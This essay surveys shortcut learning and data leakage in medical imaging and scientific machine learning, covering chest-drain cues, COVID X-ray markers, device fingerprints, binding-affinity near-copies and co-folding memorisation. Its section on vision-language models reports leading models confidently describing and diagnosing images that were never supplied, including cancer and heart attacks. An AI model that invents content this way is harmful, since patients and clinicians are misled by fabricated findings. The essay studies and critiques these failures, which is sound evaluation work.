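An untreated collapsed lung can kill, but one with a drain in place is usually harmless. The network therefore performed worse on patients who still needed help than on those whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated. The overall figure of 0.87 matched the published result for this type of network and did not reveal the problem.

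These figures don't quite prove that the network used the tube, because doctors are more likely to drain a large collapse, and a large collapse may be easier to see. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) offers further evidence that such detectors rely on drains. Earlier work had found that they perform differently for men and women. The researchers found the same gap with the natural mix of cases (p < 0.001), but it was no longer significant after they balanced the cases by the presence of a drain (p > 0.1). They conclude that reliance on drains causes much of the gap.

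A shortcut based on recognising the hospital failed in Indiana, but one based on chest drains might not, because hospitals everywhere use drains to treat collapsed lungs. Zech and colleagues warned in 2018 that a model using such a feature could generalise well and still be of little clinical use. A model that detects drains rather than collapsed lungs could pass external validation at ten hospitals and still miss untreated patients in all of their emergency departments.

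### COVID-19 and the source of the images

Early in the pandemic, many research groups reported models that accurately detected COVID-19 from chest X-rays. Their training data often combined one collection in which every patient had COVID-19 with another in which nobody did. Any systematic difference between the collections then predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a detector. The 408 positive images in their first dataset came from an online repository that had gathered them largely from figures in scientific papers, while the 112,120 negative images came from the NIH. The second dataset was meant to be cleaner, with positive and negative images from the same region of Spain. Networks trained on the first dataset did well on held-out images from it but lost half of their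 predictive performance on the second. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did well on held-out images from their own dataset and badly on the other, so drawing all the images from one region was not enough to make the networks generalize.

The team checked whether something other than shortcut learning could explain the drop in performance. Simpler networks had the same problem. The Spanish patients might have tested positive for the virus without showing signs of it in their lungs, so the researchers counted only images in which a radiologist had noted such signs, but the drop remained.

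To learn what the networks were using, the researchers produced attribution maps, which show how much each part of an image contributed to the output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the edges of the image and the small letters that technicians place on an X-ray to mark left and right, which had a different style in each collection. To check whether these features mattered, the researchers altered the images. In one pair, swapping the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray lowered the log-odds of COVID-19 by 5.63 for the positive image and raised them by 13.85 for the negative one. Each increase of 1 in the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so a rise of 13.85 multiplies them by about a million. Swapping randomly chosen patches of the same size had far less effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they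 tended to be in the positive images, raised the log-odds by 6.57.

The networks had probably learned something about the disease as well. When DeGrave and colleagues trained a separate system to turn negative images into convincing positive ones, it clouded the lungs as well as changing the markers. They attribute only a minority of the performance to real signs of disease, because half of it disappeared in new hospitals and part of the rest could come from shortcuts that work in both the original and new hospitals. For example, a network can recognise a patient's sex in any hospital, and sex would help if more men than women had COVID-19 in both places. As with the chest drains, a good external result can't rule out a shortcut.

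Later work found the same kind of problem in another popular collection. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each check whether one simple image property separates the positive images from the negative ones. Sharpness and contrast each did so in COVIDx, an open dataset assembled by computer scientists, but neither did in three datasets curated by medical professionals. One of those three was the Spanish collection that had supplied the positive images for DeGrave's second dataset. This is compatible with DeGrave's result, because DeGrave's team had added negative images from elsewhere and because an image can contain many clues besides sharpness and contrast.

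### Devices of the same model

A hospital group may not avoid these problems by buying identical machines. Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026), in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, studied four photoacoustic imaging devices of the same commercial model. In this newer technique, laser pulses make tissue emit sound waves, and a detector turns the sound into a map of, for instance, blood oxygen. Each device left its own traces in the images, such as streaks from broken sensors and a characteristic pattern of noise.

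Two of the devices had scanned the calves of 142 healthy volunteers and 153 patients with peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries in the legs. The researchers filled in the readings of broken sensors and reduced the noise, although some noise probably remained. A network still told the two devices apart perfectly, with an AUC of 1.0. Given only a patch of 3 by 3 millimetres, about 1% of the image, it reached an AUC of 0.98.

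They then trained networks to diagnose the disease, using sets of cases that differed in how strongly device and diagnosis were linked. They measured the link with the phi coefficient, which is 0 if there is no link and 1 or −1 if the device determines the diagnosis. When both devices and both diagnoses are equally common, predicting the diagnosis from the device alone would be right in 75% of cases at a phi of 0.5 or −0.5, and in 62.5% at 0.25 or −0.25. A network trained at −0.5 did well on test sets with the same link or a stronger one, and steadily worse as the link weakened and reversed. It tended to classify patients as ill if their data came from one device and healthy if it came from the other. This bias was already visible at 0.25, an imbalance that could easily arise by chance in a small study, and at the extreme the networks' diagnoses depended only on the device.

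Networks trained on balanced data, with a phi of 0, performed about equally well on both devices, although the device could still be identified from the images. A recognisable device therefore does harm only when it also predicts the diagnosis. The disease, with an AUC of about 0.77, was also much harder to detect than the device, which made the device an attractive clue even when it was only weakly linked to the diagnosis. Bender and colleagues note that their two devices were different versions of the same model, which may account for part of the difference between them. They also warn that a single device changes as its sensors age. If a study scans all its patients before its healthy volunteers, a network can use the age of the sensors to predict the diagnosis.

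Even the networks trained on balanced data contained information about the device in their early and intermediate layers. This matters for foundation models, which are large pretrained networks whose internal features other developers reuse for many tasks. In pathology, such a model converts a microscope slide into a list of numbers, and a hospital can train a small classifier on those numbers. If the numbers include traces of the laboratory that prepared the slide, the classifier can learn a shortcut wherever laboratory and diagnosis are linked. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in radiation oncology* (Zhu, Gou and colleagues, 2026) credits the company Paige with reducing such institutional bias by training pathology models on data from hundreds of institutions in dozens of countries. This variety makes any one laboratory less useful as a clue to the diagnosis. But according to Bender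 and colleagues, variety works only if the sample is large enough and if devices, conditions and diagnoses are evenly represented.

### Answering without the image

Vision-language models are general models that take images and text as input and answer in text. People use them for medical questions, among many others, and developers often report their scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers. Because a question about an X-ray contains text as well as a picture, a model can sometimes work out the answer from the text alone, which is a new kind of shortcut.

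In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models questions about images without supplying the images, and called it a mirage when a model described the missing image without any sign of doubt. Across 20 subject areas, the models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, did this more than 60% of the time on average. With the extra instructions common in benchmark testing, most did it 90% to 100% of the time. The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose nonexistent scans, skin photographs and heart traces, 200 times for each type. It often declined or reported a normal result, but it diagnosed disease more often overall. Its diagnoses included heart attacks and skin cancer, so a patient whose photograph failed to upload could receive a cancer diagnosis.

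To measure what this means for benchmarks, the study defines a mirage score:

mirage score = accuracy without the images / accuracy with the images

The team calculated it for Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. Their average scores over six benchmarks were between 70% and 80%. Scores on individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones at the upper end. The team also trained a small language model that can't process images on the text of a large set of chest X-ray questions. On held-out questions from the same benchmark, it beat every leading vision-language model tested, and radiologists by more than 10% on average.

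A year earlier, in *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) ran similar stress tests on six models released in 2024 and 2025. They used multiple-choice questions from two medical journals, the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*. Each question combines a short case history with one or more images. The table shows their accuracy figures and the mirage score calculated from them.

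| Model | NEJM, with / without images | Mirage score | JAMA, with / without images | Mirage score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9% / 67.6% | 84% | 86.6% / 82.9% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% / 65.0% | 81% | 84.8% / 74.9% | 88% |
| o3 | 80.9% / 67.0% | 83% | 84.8% / 82.7% | 98% |
| o4-mini | 75.9% / 66.5% | 88% | 80.5% / 78.4% | 97% |
| GPT-4o | 66.9% / 37.3% | 56% | 69.9% / 68.9% | 99% |
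| DeepSeek-VL2 | 33.2% / 25.3% | 76% | 38.2% / 32.6% | 85% |

The mirage score doesn't correct for lucky guesses, so a model that guessed at random in both conditions would score 100%. DeepSeek-VL2's 76% on the NEJM questions is close to Gemini's 81%, but DeepSeek-VL2 answered few questions correctly in either condition. Subtracting the accuracy of random guessing from both accuracies before dividing gives a fairer score.

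### A flaw in the benchmark or in the model

A high mirage score shows that a benchmark is a poor test of whether a model can interpret images. It is weaker evidence of what the model does when it has an image. A doctor would also suspect pneumonia before looking at the X-ray if the case history mentioned a fever and a productive cough. The text-only model that beat radiologists had only the questions to work from, so its result demonstrates a fault in them.

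Gu and colleagues tried to exclude such questions. They selected 175 NEJM items that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image, and whose text gave no clue. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. GPT-5 got 66.3% right with the images and 37.7% without them. That is a mirage score of 57%, or 38% after the correction for guessing:

(37.7 − 20) / (66.3 − 20) ≈ 0.38

The remaining success probably came from the answer options. When the researchers replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, GPT-5's accuracy without images fell to 20%, the rate expected from guessing. If the model had been using any information about the case, this change should have made the questions easier, as it did when the images were included and accuracy rose from 66.3% to 90.9%. Without the images, the model had apparently relied on which diagnoses tend to appear together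 in a question and which of them tends to be correct, or had memorised questions available online.

The next experiment tested the models with an image present. For 40 questions, the researchers swapped the picture for one that matched a different answer option and left the text unchanged. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. Gu and colleagues take this as a sign that the models rely on learned pairings of pictures and answers. But the models also used the images, since a model that ignored them would have given the same answer before and after the swap. GPT-5 had answered incorrectly in only 16.7% of cases before the swap, so its accuracy afterward could have been at most 16.7%, rather than 51.7%, if it had ignored the pictures. The study acknowledges that accuracy may also have fallen partly because the new pictures were harder to read.

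Confidently describing an image that isn't there is a fault of the model, and improving the benchmark won't fix it. The model should point out that the image is missing. GPT-4o, the oldest OpenAI model tested, often did so on the 175 questions. It behaved most safely but got the lowest score, 3.4% accuracy without images, because the benchmark gives no credit for declining to answer.

Asadi and colleagues found another sign that mirages are more than good guesses. When they told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, it did worse than when they let it assume there was an image. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) propose that two processes produce mirages. In one, the model answers from patterns in wording without engaging with visual content. In the other, it forms an internal representation of an image that doesn't exist and reasons from that.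 Better-written questions would help against the first process but not the second.

Ben-Levi and colleagues' evidence comes from two open models whose internal activity they could record. They labelled an answer as mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words with and without the image, and as genuine if the model without the image replied that it couldn't answer. They then trained simple classifiers to tell the two kinds apart from the model's activity while the image was present. On radiology questions, the best classifiers were right about 96% to 98% of the time when they could compare pairs of answers, while ordinary ones were right only 61% to 75% of the time. The labels are a rough substitute for knowing whether the model used the image. A model that uses a normal X-ray to correctly identify it as normal could be labelled mirage-like because it would have given the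 same answer without the image. Ben-Levi and colleagues present the two processes as a hypothesis and leave the causal test to later work.

### Why training permits a model to ignore the image

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace mirages to the way these models learn. Standard training penalises a model according to how improbable it considered the correct answer. They prove that the best possible model that ignores images pays only a limited extra penalty compared with the best possible model that uses them:

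extra penalty = H(answer | question) − H(answer | question, image)

H is the average uncertainty about the answer, given what follows the bar. If the question alone usually predicts the answer, the extra penalty for ignoring the image is small. Suppose the question in the training data is "Is there a fracture?" and the answer is "no" in 90% of cases. A model that always reads the image perfectly has no uncertainty left. One that ignores the image and always gives "no" a probability of 90% incurs an average penalty of 0.47 bits. If the answer is "no" in 99% of cases, the extra penalty is only 0.08 bits. More data with the same mix of answers would not change this difference. Because the language part of the model is trained extensively before it receives any images, learning starts from a point that favours the text.

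The theory also explains why the models fail to detect that an image is missing. Ordinary training data contain no questions with absent or mismatched images, so training never penalises a model for inventing an answer to one. Ahmed's team suggest that the model fills in the kind of image that usually accompanies such a question. People tend to collect and share medical images that show something noteworthy, which would explain why the images it fills in so often show disease.

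To change this, the researchers first trained the models to match each question with its correct image. They then showed the models the same questions with a blank image, a wrong image of the same kind, or an unrelated image, and trained them to decline. They trained ten open models this way, some several times with different random seeds. The share of responses to unsuitable images that were mirages fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. Mirages on blank images disappeared, and most of the remaining ones occurred with wrong images of the right kind, such as another patient's chest X-ray. The training also made the models sometimes decline to answer when the image was suitable. In four training runs of the same model, the rate of such refusals ranged from 3.5% to 25%, so the usefulness of the trained model depends partly on chance.

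The practical success supports the second part of the explanation more than the first. When the researchers trained a model using only the contrast between images, which is the part their proof covers, mirages stayed near the original level. Mirages decreased when the researchers showed the models unsuitable images and taught them to decline.

It is uncertain how far these findings apply to the leading models of late 2026. The commercial models in the mirage study and in Gu's tests date from 2024 and 2025, and the open models in Ahmed's experiments include small ones from the same period. Gu and colleagues found modest gains from one generation to the next, even on their stricter tests. But Asadi and colleagues found that the newest version of a model sometimes produced more mirages than its predecessors, so better general ability doesn't necessarily mean fewer mirages.

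Recent work also finds weaknesses when models are given the image. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (November 2026) reports that both general and medically adapted models failed on particular chest X-ray findings even though their average accuracy was acceptable. The researchers confirmed the main result on images of collapsed lungs in which a radiologist had outlined every collapse, so faulty labels are an unlikely explanation. This is another case of hidden stratification, and as with the subtle hip fractures, it doesn't by itself show that the models used a shortcut.

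### Products in use

There is less evidence about shortcuts in marketed products. Most studies of shortcuts examine models that researchers built or could run freely, because finding a shortcut requires many test images and a record of the suspected confounders. Documents about commercial products usually report overall performance instead. For example, Badgeley and colleagues cite a letter from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reporting that readers' AUC rose from 0.84 to 0.89 when they used OsteoDetect, a commercial fracture detector. This result is useful because it measures how people perform with the software, but it doesn't show whether the software relies only on the bone or partly on the circumstances of the scan. The gain could be smaller in a hospital where those circumstances differ.

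The best-known failure of a deployed system involves a model that uses patient records to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software company Epic supplied it to many hospitals. Zhu and colleagues report that it looked promising during development, but in independent evaluations it missed many cases and raised too many false alarms. They attribute this largely to the training data, which identified sepsis by billing codes assigned afterwards instead of by the patient's condition at the time. Staff who receive constant false alarms start to ignore them.

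Nobody in that account demonstrated a shortcut, but hospital records offer many. Badgeley and colleagues describe an earlier study of laboratory tests associated with a patient's risk of death. For 68% of these tests, the time when the doctor ordered the test predicted death better than the result did. Doctors order tests at unusual hours when they are worried about a patient, so a warning system trained on such records can score well by detecting that a doctor is already worried. Like the network that recognised chest drains, it would be most accurate for patients who are already receiving attention.

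Other products failed for reasons that have little to do with shortcuts. Zhu and colleagues mention a Google programme in Thailand to screen for diabetic eye disease, which struggled partly because the software couldn't handle poor-quality photographs and the local infrastructure was unreliable. They also describe software that outlines organs for radiotherapy. It sometimes draws an outline in the wrong part of the body, yet hospitals use it routinely and save time, because staff check and correct the outlines. This works because a misplaced outline is obvious, whereas nobody can tell from a reassuring score on a chest X-ray that it depended on the absence of a tube.

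A shortcut injures a patient only if the model is in use, it is wrong about that patient, and a clinician acts on the error. The four X-ray studies establish only that models can be wrong in this way. The sepsis evaluations establish poor performance in real hospitals, but they measured missed cases and false alarms, not how many patients the software harmed. Complaints and product recalls are unlikely to show whether shortcuts have injured patients, because a collapsed lung that the software missed looks like any other missed diagnosis. A radiologist found the drain pattern only by reviewing the errors and recording which patients had a tube.

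## Scientific research: when the shortcut becomes the finding

A missed collapsed lung eventually shows in the patient, even if nobody traces the error to software, but a false research result may never be noticed. Researchers often ask a model about cases that nobody has measured, such as how a newly designed molecule will bind to a protein, so they can't check the output against a known answer. These cases also tend to differ from the training data, because nobody needs predictions for cases that are already known. Researchers then publish the output or use it to choose the next experiment, and others build on it. Researchers had cited one 2020 *Nature* paper on cancer more than 600 times before anyone noticed a data fault of a kind that exaggerates a model's accuracy, according to AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*.

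*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) contrasts scientific research with engineering. A company can try a product on a small scale first, and a rough idea of its performance is often enough to decide whether to release it. A scientific claim may rest on the measured performance, so a small error in the measurement can overturn the claim.

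### Knee X-rays and beer

In a 2024 study in *Scientific Reports*, Hill, Koback and Schilling trained ResNet18, a small standard image classifier, to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided refried beans or beer. The task was deliberately absurd. The images came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a collection of more than 25,000 knee X-rays, and the labels came from patients' answers to dietary surveys. The model's AUC was 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer (Health Imaging, *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*), compared with 0.5 for guessing.

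The X-rays contained plenty of information that could help. According to ZME Science, the researchers' models identified a patient's sex with 98.7% accuracy, the clinic with 98.2% and the patient's race with 92.1%. Models could also recognise the X-ray machine's manufacturer and the year of the scan. An earlier conference paper on the same collection, *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* (Koback, Hill and colleagues, 2024), found that patients' characteristics and medical outcomes differed significantly between clinics.

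A modest difference between clinics is enough to produce such a result. Suppose that two clinics each contribute 100 patients, and that 60 avoid beer at the first but only 30 at the second. A rule that considers nothing but the clinic would rank everyone from the first clinic higher. Of the 90 people who avoid beer, 66.7% come from there, compared with 36.4% of the 110 who drink it, so the rule's AUC is:

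0.5 × (1 + 0.667 − 0.364) ≈ 0.65

This is already higher than the real result for beans.

It is less certain which of these clues the models used. NHPR's *Dartmouth study shows AI could be ‘double-edged sword’ in medical research* (2024) reports that the predictions depended on race, sex, location and scanner. The researchers were more careful in the paper, pointing out that a model able to learn a variable doesn't necessarily use it for another task. They also tried to remove the influence of individual confounders, such as the clinic and the manufacturer. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* describes these attempts as only marginally successful, because the models then learned other patterns.

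A model that stays accurate after each confounder is removed isn't necessarily using shortcuts, because it would also stay accurate if beer really did leave a trace in the knee. Background knowledge rules that out here, since nobody has a plausible account of how beans or beer would show in the joint. Some of the clues are real anatomical differences. Men's and women's knees differ, so if more men drink beer, an accurate reading of the bone will help predict who drinks it without revealing anything about beer's effect on the knee.

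Hill and colleagues therefore deny that their result is a discovery. They write that "Deep learning was designed for prediction, not hypothesis testing", and a new medical finding needs far more proof than a correlation somewhere in an image. This was obvious because the question was absurd, but it might have been missed if the question had been plausible. Attribution maps wouldn't necessarily have exposed the mistake, because *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* reports that the maps for the bean predictions were spurious too. Schilling told NHPR that the reason for a prediction hardly matters when a bank wants to block a fraudulent card payment. It matters in medical research because the reason is the finding that researchers publish.

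Significance tests don't protect against shortcuts either. *The evaluation crisis in artificial intelligence‐driven computational biology* (Khang, Ho and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Venet and colleagues on gene signatures, which are sets of genes whose activity supposedly predicts how a cancer will develop. Many sets that the team picked at random predicted the course of the disease with highly significant p-values.

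### Data leakage and near-copies

The knee models could predict the survey answers in that collection as well as their scores indicated. In many other studies, the score is wrong because of data leakage, where training or testing involves information that would not be available in real use.

Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish eight types of data leakage. Four arise when researchers fail to keep test cases out of model building. For example, they may add artificial variants of cases to a small dataset before splitting it, so that variants of the same case end up in both the training and test sets. In a fifth type, a feature reveals the answer, as when a model predicts high blood pressure from a patient's use of drugs for it. The other three arise when the test cases don't represent the cases the claim is about. The test data may be older than the training data even though the model is meant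 to predict the future, or both may come from the same patients. Researchers may also leave out certain cases, as in an autism study that excluded borderline cases, which are the hardest to diagnose.

Some of these faults are also shortcuts. The blood-pressure drug is a confounder that will be missing when doctors diagnose a new patient. Kapoor and Narayanan count the pneumonia detectors that recognised hospitals as a case of leakage through biased sampling. A duplicate instead lets a model score well by remembering an answer, which hides whatever the model failed to learn. Near-copies are harder to find than exact copies because two proteins with different names may have almost the same shape.

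In their 2023 survey, Kapoor and Narayanan found 22 papers documenting leakage in 294 studies across 17 fields. By May 2024 their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 41 papers covering 648 affected studies in 30 fields. Individual reviews found pitfalls in 156 of 171 studies in legal prediction, 53 of 100 in neuropsychiatry and 18 of 122 in neuroimaging. These shares don't show how common leakage is in science generally, since the list includes only reviews that found errors. Kapoor and Narayanan treat their total as a lower bound because most reviewers read the papers without checking the code.

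Kapoor and Narayanan checked the code in one field, the prediction of civil war. Four papers in leading political science journals had reported that complex machine-learning models clearly outperformed logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. In three of them, the researchers had filled in missing values in a way that mixed training and test data. The fourth used features that stood in for the outcome. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected these errors, which nobody could have found by reading the papers, the complex models were not substantively better than logistic regression in any of the four cases.

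More recent work suggests that the problem has continued. Khang and colleagues, writing in September 2026, describe many results in computational biology that did not hold up when re-examined. They call a test case with a near-copy in the training data a doppelgänger. One model seemed to predict the mutations in a lung tumour from a microscope image, but later analyses suggested that it might have exploited confounders or duplicate samples. Another model, DeepFam, predicts what a protein does. It worked well on proteins similar to those in its training data, but poorly on distant relatives within the same families, and it gave confident wrong answers for functions absent from training.

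Even without duplicates, readers who compare published scores can choose the worse method if it was tested on easier cases. In an invented example from the same paper, method A gets 95% of easy cases and 50% of hard ones right, while method B gets 99% and 60%. If researchers test A on 900 easy and 100 hard cases, and B on 100 easy and 900 hard ones, A scores 90.5% and B scores 63.9%.

### Predicting how tightly a drug binds

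Drug discovery offers the most detailed evidence of how near-copies distort a field. Most drugs are small molecules, called ligands, that attach to a protein and change what it does. Chemists want to know how tightly a proposed ligand would bind before they spend money making it. Researchers usually train models to predict this on PDBbind, a database of 19,443 protein–ligand complexes with measured binding strengths. They usually test the models on the CASF benchmark, whose 2016 version contains 285 complexes.

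Researchers had doubted the benchmark for some time. *The Impact of Data on Structure-Based Binding Affinity Predictions* notes that all the proteins and a third of the ligands in the test set also occur in the training data, although never in the same combination. In *Leak Proof PDBBind*, Li, Guan and colleagues (2024) reorganised the database to separate similar proteins and ligands, then retrained four prediction methods on it.

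In *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction*, Graber, Stockinger and colleagues (2025) compared every test complex with every training complex. They counted two complexes as near-copies if the proteins had similar shapes, the ligands were chemically similar and sat in similar positions, and the binding strengths were close. By this standard, 49% of the test complexes had a near-copy in the training data.

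To test how well copying alone would predict binding strength, they wrote a program that does no learning and instead averages the binding strengths of the five training complexes most similar to each test complex. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.716 with the measurements, competitive with some published deep-learning models. A version that compared only the ligands and ignored the proteins reached 0.707.

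The researchers then built a cleaned training set, PDBbind CleanSplit. They removed the 4% of training complexes that resembled a test complex or shared its ligand at a similar binding strength, and another 7.8% to thin out clusters of near-copies within the training set. They retrained two leading models, Pafnucy and GenScore, because missing code or data made it virtually impossible to retrain most of the others. They also developed their own model, GEMS. The table shows the typical error (root-mean-square error) on the 2016 benchmark. An error of 1 corresponds to a factor of ten in the binding constant.

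| Method | Trained on PDBbind | Trained on CleanSplit |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the five most similar complexes | 1.517 | 1.648 |
| Average of the five complexes with the most similar ligands | 1.539 | 1.711 |
| Pafnucy | 1.046 | 1.484 |
| GEMS | 1.223 | 1.308 |
| GEMS without any information about the protein | 1.424 | 1.572 |

Pafnucy had the best result of any model tested on the whole benchmark when it was trained on the original data. When it was trained on the cleaned data, its typical error rose from a factor of about 11 to a factor of about 30, close to the look-up program's error. GenScore's accuracy fell much less, and its typical error on the cleaned data was a factor of about 23 (1.362 log units), so leakage doesn't inflate every model's results equally.

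The most persuasive comparison uses the 144 test complexes that never had a near-copy in PDBbind. GEMS's error on these fell from 1.483 when trained on the original data to 1.367 when trained on the smaller, cleaned set. Removing redundant data improved predictions for new cases, which fits the idea that near-copies had made the model more likely to memorise.

Graber and colleagues go further and conclude that GEMS understands the interaction between protein and ligand, since it does much worse without the protein. The figures support a weaker conclusion. Even on cleaned data, the version without the protein had a smaller error than the look-up program, so the ligand alone still reveals a good deal about the answer. GEMS also did poorly on the cleaned data at first and improved after the team substantially changed its design. If the benchmark score guided those changes, the final result somewhat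 overstates how well GEMS performs.

### Predicting where a drug binds

Related models, called co-folding models, predict the shape of the whole complex, including the ligand's position and orientation. They include AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and the Boltz series, and they take as input the protein's amino acid sequence and a chemical description of the ligand. On a common benchmark, AlphaFold 3 placed about 81% of ligands within 2 ångströms (roughly the width of an atom) of their true position, without any information about where on the protein they bind.

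Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested whether four co-folding models respond to changes that should prevent binding. They began with CDK2, a protein that binds the energy-carrying molecule ATP, and altered the 11 amino acids that touch the ATP. In one version they replaced all 11 with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes most of the contacts that hold ATP in place. In another they used phenylalanine, whose bulky rings should fill the pocket where ATP binds. In a third they replaced each amino acid with one of very different size and polarity.

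With glycine, all four models still put ATP in the same place. With phenylalanine, two left it entirely inside the pocket and the others moved it only partly, and several predictions contained physically impossible overlaps between atoms. CDK2 with ATP was in the models' training data, so Masters and colleagues repeated the test with MEK1 bound to an inhibitor, a complex absent from that data. Three models placed the inhibitor almost correctly before the changes and in nearly the same position after each of them. RoseTTAFold never placed it correctly.

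The researchers also ran physical simulations to check their expectation that the ligand, ATP, should leave the pocket. The probability of finding ATP there was 61% for the normal protein, 42% for the glycine version and 0% for the other two. The glycine test is therefore weak evidence against the models, because ATP might well stay, but the other two tests are much stronger evidence.

The simulations also change how to interpret a glucose experiment in which the team blocked the sugar's binding groups one at a time. Chai-1 moved the glucose out of the pocket after the first change, which Masters and colleagues took as the expected response. But in the simulation, the glucose stayed bound 81% of the time after one change and only 6% after two. Chai-1 had therefore moved the glucose too early. Boltz-1 still placed it near the pocket when every group was blocked.

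To see whether the problem was widespread, the team altered the pockets of all 285 complexes in the 2016 CASF set and ran AlphaFold 3 on them. Among high-confidence predictions, 78% placed the ligand correctly for the normal proteins, and 42% to 52% still placed it in the same position for the altered ones. AlphaFold 3 therefore responded to many of the changes but missed a large share, and its confidence score didn't reliably identify the failures.

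Masters and colleagues suggest a reason. Before predicting a structure, most of these models search databases for related proteins. A protein with 11 altered amino acids still has the same relatives, so the search probably returns the same results and the model receives almost the same input. The shortcut would then be to recognise the protein's family and put the ligand where that family usually binds one. This works for natural proteins but fails when a mutation has changed the pocket, which is how some tumours and microbes become resistant to drugs.

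Altered pockets are artificial, so predictions for them may have no practical use. In *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) instead used 2,600 real complexes that became public after September 2021, when the training data of AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Protenix and Boltz-1 ended. They measured how closely each complex resembled its nearest match in the training data, considering both the pocket and the ligand's position in it. All four models became less accurate as the resemblance decreased.

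To check whether unfamiliar complexes were simply harder, the researchers tested a conventional docking program, which uses approximate physics to fit a ligand into a pocket, and gave it the correct shape of each protein. It did about equally well on familiar and unfamiliar complexes, so the physics of the unfamiliar ones was not unusually difficult. This doesn't make docking the better method, because in real use nobody has the correct shape in advance. The researchers also found that, for familiar complexes, copying the ligand's position from the most similar training complex did nearly as well as AlphaFold 3.

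According to Škrinjar and colleagues, only the developers of Protenix listed memorisation as an expected limitation. Other developers, including the OpenFold3 and PEARL teams, have since used the new benchmark to examine their own models. The developers of Boltz produced a version that uses physical rules to steer its predictions, which removed most of the impossible structures but did not improve performance on unfamiliar complexes. Boltz-2, which was trained on more than 25,000 additional database entries, had no discernible advantage on them either.

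Studies from autumn 2026 confirm parts of this picture and complicate others. *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) finds that both AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-2 predict with limited accuracy how a single mutation deforms a protein, particularly when the deformation is large. *Molecular docking versus co-folding for protein–peptide pose prediction* reports that co-folding models did substantially worse on complexes that didn't overlap with their training data.

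The best evidence in the models' favour comes from *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (Kim, Correy and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had determined the structures of hundreds of unpublished ligands bound to Mac1, a coronavirus protein, and tested the models on 489 of them. AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 placed about 70% of the ligands correctly, Boltz-2 53%, and a docking program 40%. AlphaFold 3's accuracy was not meaningfully related to how similar a ligand was to those in its training data.

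This seems to contradict Škrinjar and colleagues because the two studies measured different things. Kim's team compared the ligands' chemical structures, whereas Škrinjar's compared the pocket and the ligand's position. All of Kim's ligands bind in the same pocket of one protein, and up to 326 earlier ligands for it were public before the models' training ended. A chemically new ligand can still bind there in a familiar way. The results show that these models can help a team improve ligands for a well-studied protein, but not that the models would work on a new protein.

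Kim and colleagues also found that AlphaFold 3 often placed the ligand correctly even when it had the protein's shape wrong, which would be surprising if it had derived the position from physical contacts. In 20 of the complexes, a loop of the protein had swung open by about 8 ångströms, and AlphaFold 3 missed this in all of them.

In *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?*, Hasyim (2026) examined the full range of molecular shapes that Boltz-2 can generate. The model normally returns its most probable shapes, so finding rare ones would take an enormous number of attempts. Hasyim therefore steered the sampling towards rare shapes and then corrected the statistics for the steering. Boltz-2 represented physically realistic movements, but it assigned too much probability to shapes close to the crystal structures in its training data. Hasyim concludes that the model has learned some physics but has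 also memorised training data.

### Predicting how cells respond to genetic changes

Researchers can switch a gene on or off in thousands of cells and measure how the activity of all the other genes changes. There are too many pairs of genes to test them all this way, so several groups have trained large models on data from millions of cells to predict the results.

*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compared seven deep-learning models with very simple rules. The main dataset covered 100 genes activated singly and 124 pairs activated together. The models trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the other half. One rule predicts a pair's effect by adding the two single effects. If activating one gene raises a third gene's activity by 2 units and activating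 another lowers it by 1, the rule predicts that activating both will raise it by 1. This rule can't predict any interaction between the two genes, which is the main reason for studying pairs, yet every deep-learning model had a larger error. For genes that were not activated or silenced in the training data, no model consistently beat a rule that always predicts the average response.

Losing to a simple rule shows that a model has learned little of use, but it doesn't identify a shortcut. *Systema* (Viñas Torné et al., 2025) comes closer to identifying one. It reports that in ten datasets, treated cells differed from untreated cells in consistent ways whichever gene had been changed, partly because of how researchers had selected the genes and partly because of confounders. A model can learn this general difference and score well on common measures without learning what any particular gene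 does.

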